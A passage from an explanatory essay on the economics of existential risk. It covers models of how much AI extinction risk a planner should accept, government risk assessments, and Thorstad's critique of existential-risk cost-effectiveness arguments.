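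If extra income loses value faster than that, they should accept far less risk. But Jones found that they should accept much more if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because they would then weigh the lives at risk against lives saved as well as extra income.

In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing AI risk. At the usual value of a statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth more than a year's average income. He concluded that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified under most of his assumptions, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

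Growiec and Prettner, who first circulated *The Economics of p(doom)* in 2025 and revised it in April 2026, list published estimates from near zero to almost 100%. Because these disagree so much, they don't choose one. They calculate instead the highest risk that a planner acting for all of humanity would accept. The planner values consumption $C$ according to:

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

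The number $\theta$ measures risk aversion. When it is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is above 1, well-being cannot exceed $1/(\theta-1)$, however rich people become.

The middle column below gives the paper's results if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The last column repeats the calculation with a different assumption about how well off people are today, and is not in the paper.

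| Risk aversion $\theta$ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | The same, if people now consume 50 times what they need to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 a realistic value for risk aversion, so 0.28% is their main result. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives it as 0.0028%, which is the fraction 0.0028 written as a percentage. A planner with $\theta = 1.5$ would also accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took control.

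These results depend heavily on how rich the model assumes people already are. The model sets the minimum consumption that keeps a person alive at 1, and the results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000. At that level, people with a risk aversion of 1.5 already have 99.5% of the well-being that wealth could ever give them, so the planner would be risking everything to gain the remaining 0.5%. But someone who spends $25,000 a year and could survive on $500 consumes only 50 times the minimum. Using 50 instead of 47,000 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 9%.

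This changes whether the choice of published estimate affects the decision. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, the experts' 3% and the AI researchers' 10% are all above 0.28%, so a planner using that limit should reject the technology whichever estimate they use. With a limit of 9%, the planner should accept it on the superforecasters' or experts' figure and reject it on the researchers'. Risk aversion matters enormously in either case, since the acceptable risk falls steeply down both columns.

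Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk, using a risk aversion of 1. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year forever. They claim the planner would give up at least 10% even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk.

That claim uses the wrong probability. In their illustration of LeCun's view, the total risk is about 0.01%, mainly because AI is very unlikely to take control. The payment calculation assumes that AI has taken control, at which point the illustration puts the risk at about 2%. If the planner instead faces an immediate 0.01% risk, their formula gives a payment of about 0.2% of consumption a year, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. That is still well over a thousand times the roughly $50 million that they say was spent on reducing catastrophic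 AI risks in 2020. LeCun's estimate therefore still supports their conclusion that the world spends too little, but not the 10% figure.

### What governments publish

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress required an assessment with expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Congress also asked for separate estimates of the likelihood and consequences of each major threat, where these are feasible and credible.

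RAND published the assessment in October 2024. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Impacts and eruptions have long records, so RAND could give frequencies for them. For most of the other hazards, it instead described what drives the risk, whether the risk is likely to grow over the next decade and how good the evidence is. It did not combine the six into a probability of human extinction. Because the quality of the evidence is so uneven, a total would have depended mostly on the least reliable estimates, as Ord's does.

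Britain's National Risk Register gives probabilities, but for disasters much smaller than human extinction. The 2023 edition puts the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5–25%, and its worst case is 840,000 British deaths, a little over 1% of the population. Officials use the register to plan hospital beds, supplies and emergency services, so it covers the worst cases they can reasonably prepare for, which exclude extinction.

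The register's scale would also hide most of the disagreement about extinction. Its lowest band covers every risk below 0.2% in five years. Ord's total, at a constant rate, is 0.9% in five years and would fall in the next band up. The superforecasters' figure is about 0.06% and would fall in the lowest band, as would a risk of one in a trillion.

The United Nations has mostly avoided numbers. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres called for more work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks and proposed a regular report on global risks, but gave no probability of extinction. A disputed percentage would probably do little to help a document that needs support from nearly 200 governments, and its proposals for monitoring and cooperation don't depend on one.

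### When a higher risk makes prevention less valuable

In the American example, a higher risk made prevention more valuable because only people alive today counted. Counting future generations can reverse this. Suppose the risk is $r$ in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth the same. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, the chance of surviving it rises by $f \times r$. Surviving it is worth $1/r$ centuries on average, counting this one and those that follow, so the gain is:

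$$f \times r \times \frac{1}{r} = f$$

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk is 1% or 17%, because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Other kinds of reduction are worth less when the risk is high.

| Gain, in centuries | Risk of 1% a century | Risk of 17% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
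| Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Cutting every century's risk by a tenth | 11 | 0.65 |

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for biosecurity. They assumed that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1% in every century, and that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. Under their estimates of the risk from war and terrorism, a life-year costs between $18 and $50.

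Their calculation leaves out every other way humanity could die out. Thorstad finds that if the total risk is 20% a century, a life-year costs $7,100 to $20,000, because humanity would probably not survive for long even if it were saved from a pandemic. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, or $1,800 to $5,000 if the total risk is 1% a century. A donor could do better by giving to the best health charities, which can save a life-year for about $100. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year, however, so some might still fund the programme.

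Thorstad makes a related criticism of Bostrom, who argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplies the reduction by $10^{16}$ future lives, spread over a billion years. The reduction is more demanding than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over those ten million centuries. To achieve it, humanity must end up with at least a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

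There may also be far fewer future people than these calculations assume. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have 1.66 children on average. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

The main reply is that the risk won't stay high. Suppose it is 17% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survived this century, it would then last another 1,000 centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 17 centuries instead of 0.1. Ord expects the risk to fall in this way, and Thorstad accepts that such a fall would restore the case for prevention. But he doubts that later generations would keep the risk so low, because each would bear the full burden of its precautions and only a small part of the loss from extinction. Nor can any generation force its successors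 to be careful.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's growth model, people spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk may rise at first, but it can eventually fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. This depends on people acting together, which Thorstad doubts they will do.

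The case for prevention doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall, though. If you give a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% and a 90% chance that it stays at 17%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 1.8 centuries in expectation, 18 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay at 17%. Similarly, the British Treasury lowers its discount rate for benefits more than 30 years away because, when the right rate is uncertain, the lower possible rates matter most in the long run. A critic therefore has to show that a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely, not just less likely than Ord thinks.

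Governments can also avoid the dispute by following Shulman and Thornley. Thorstad's argument is about how many people will live after we prevent a catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't count those people. For a government concerned only with its present citizens, a 17% risk is still a much stronger reason to act than a 1% risk.
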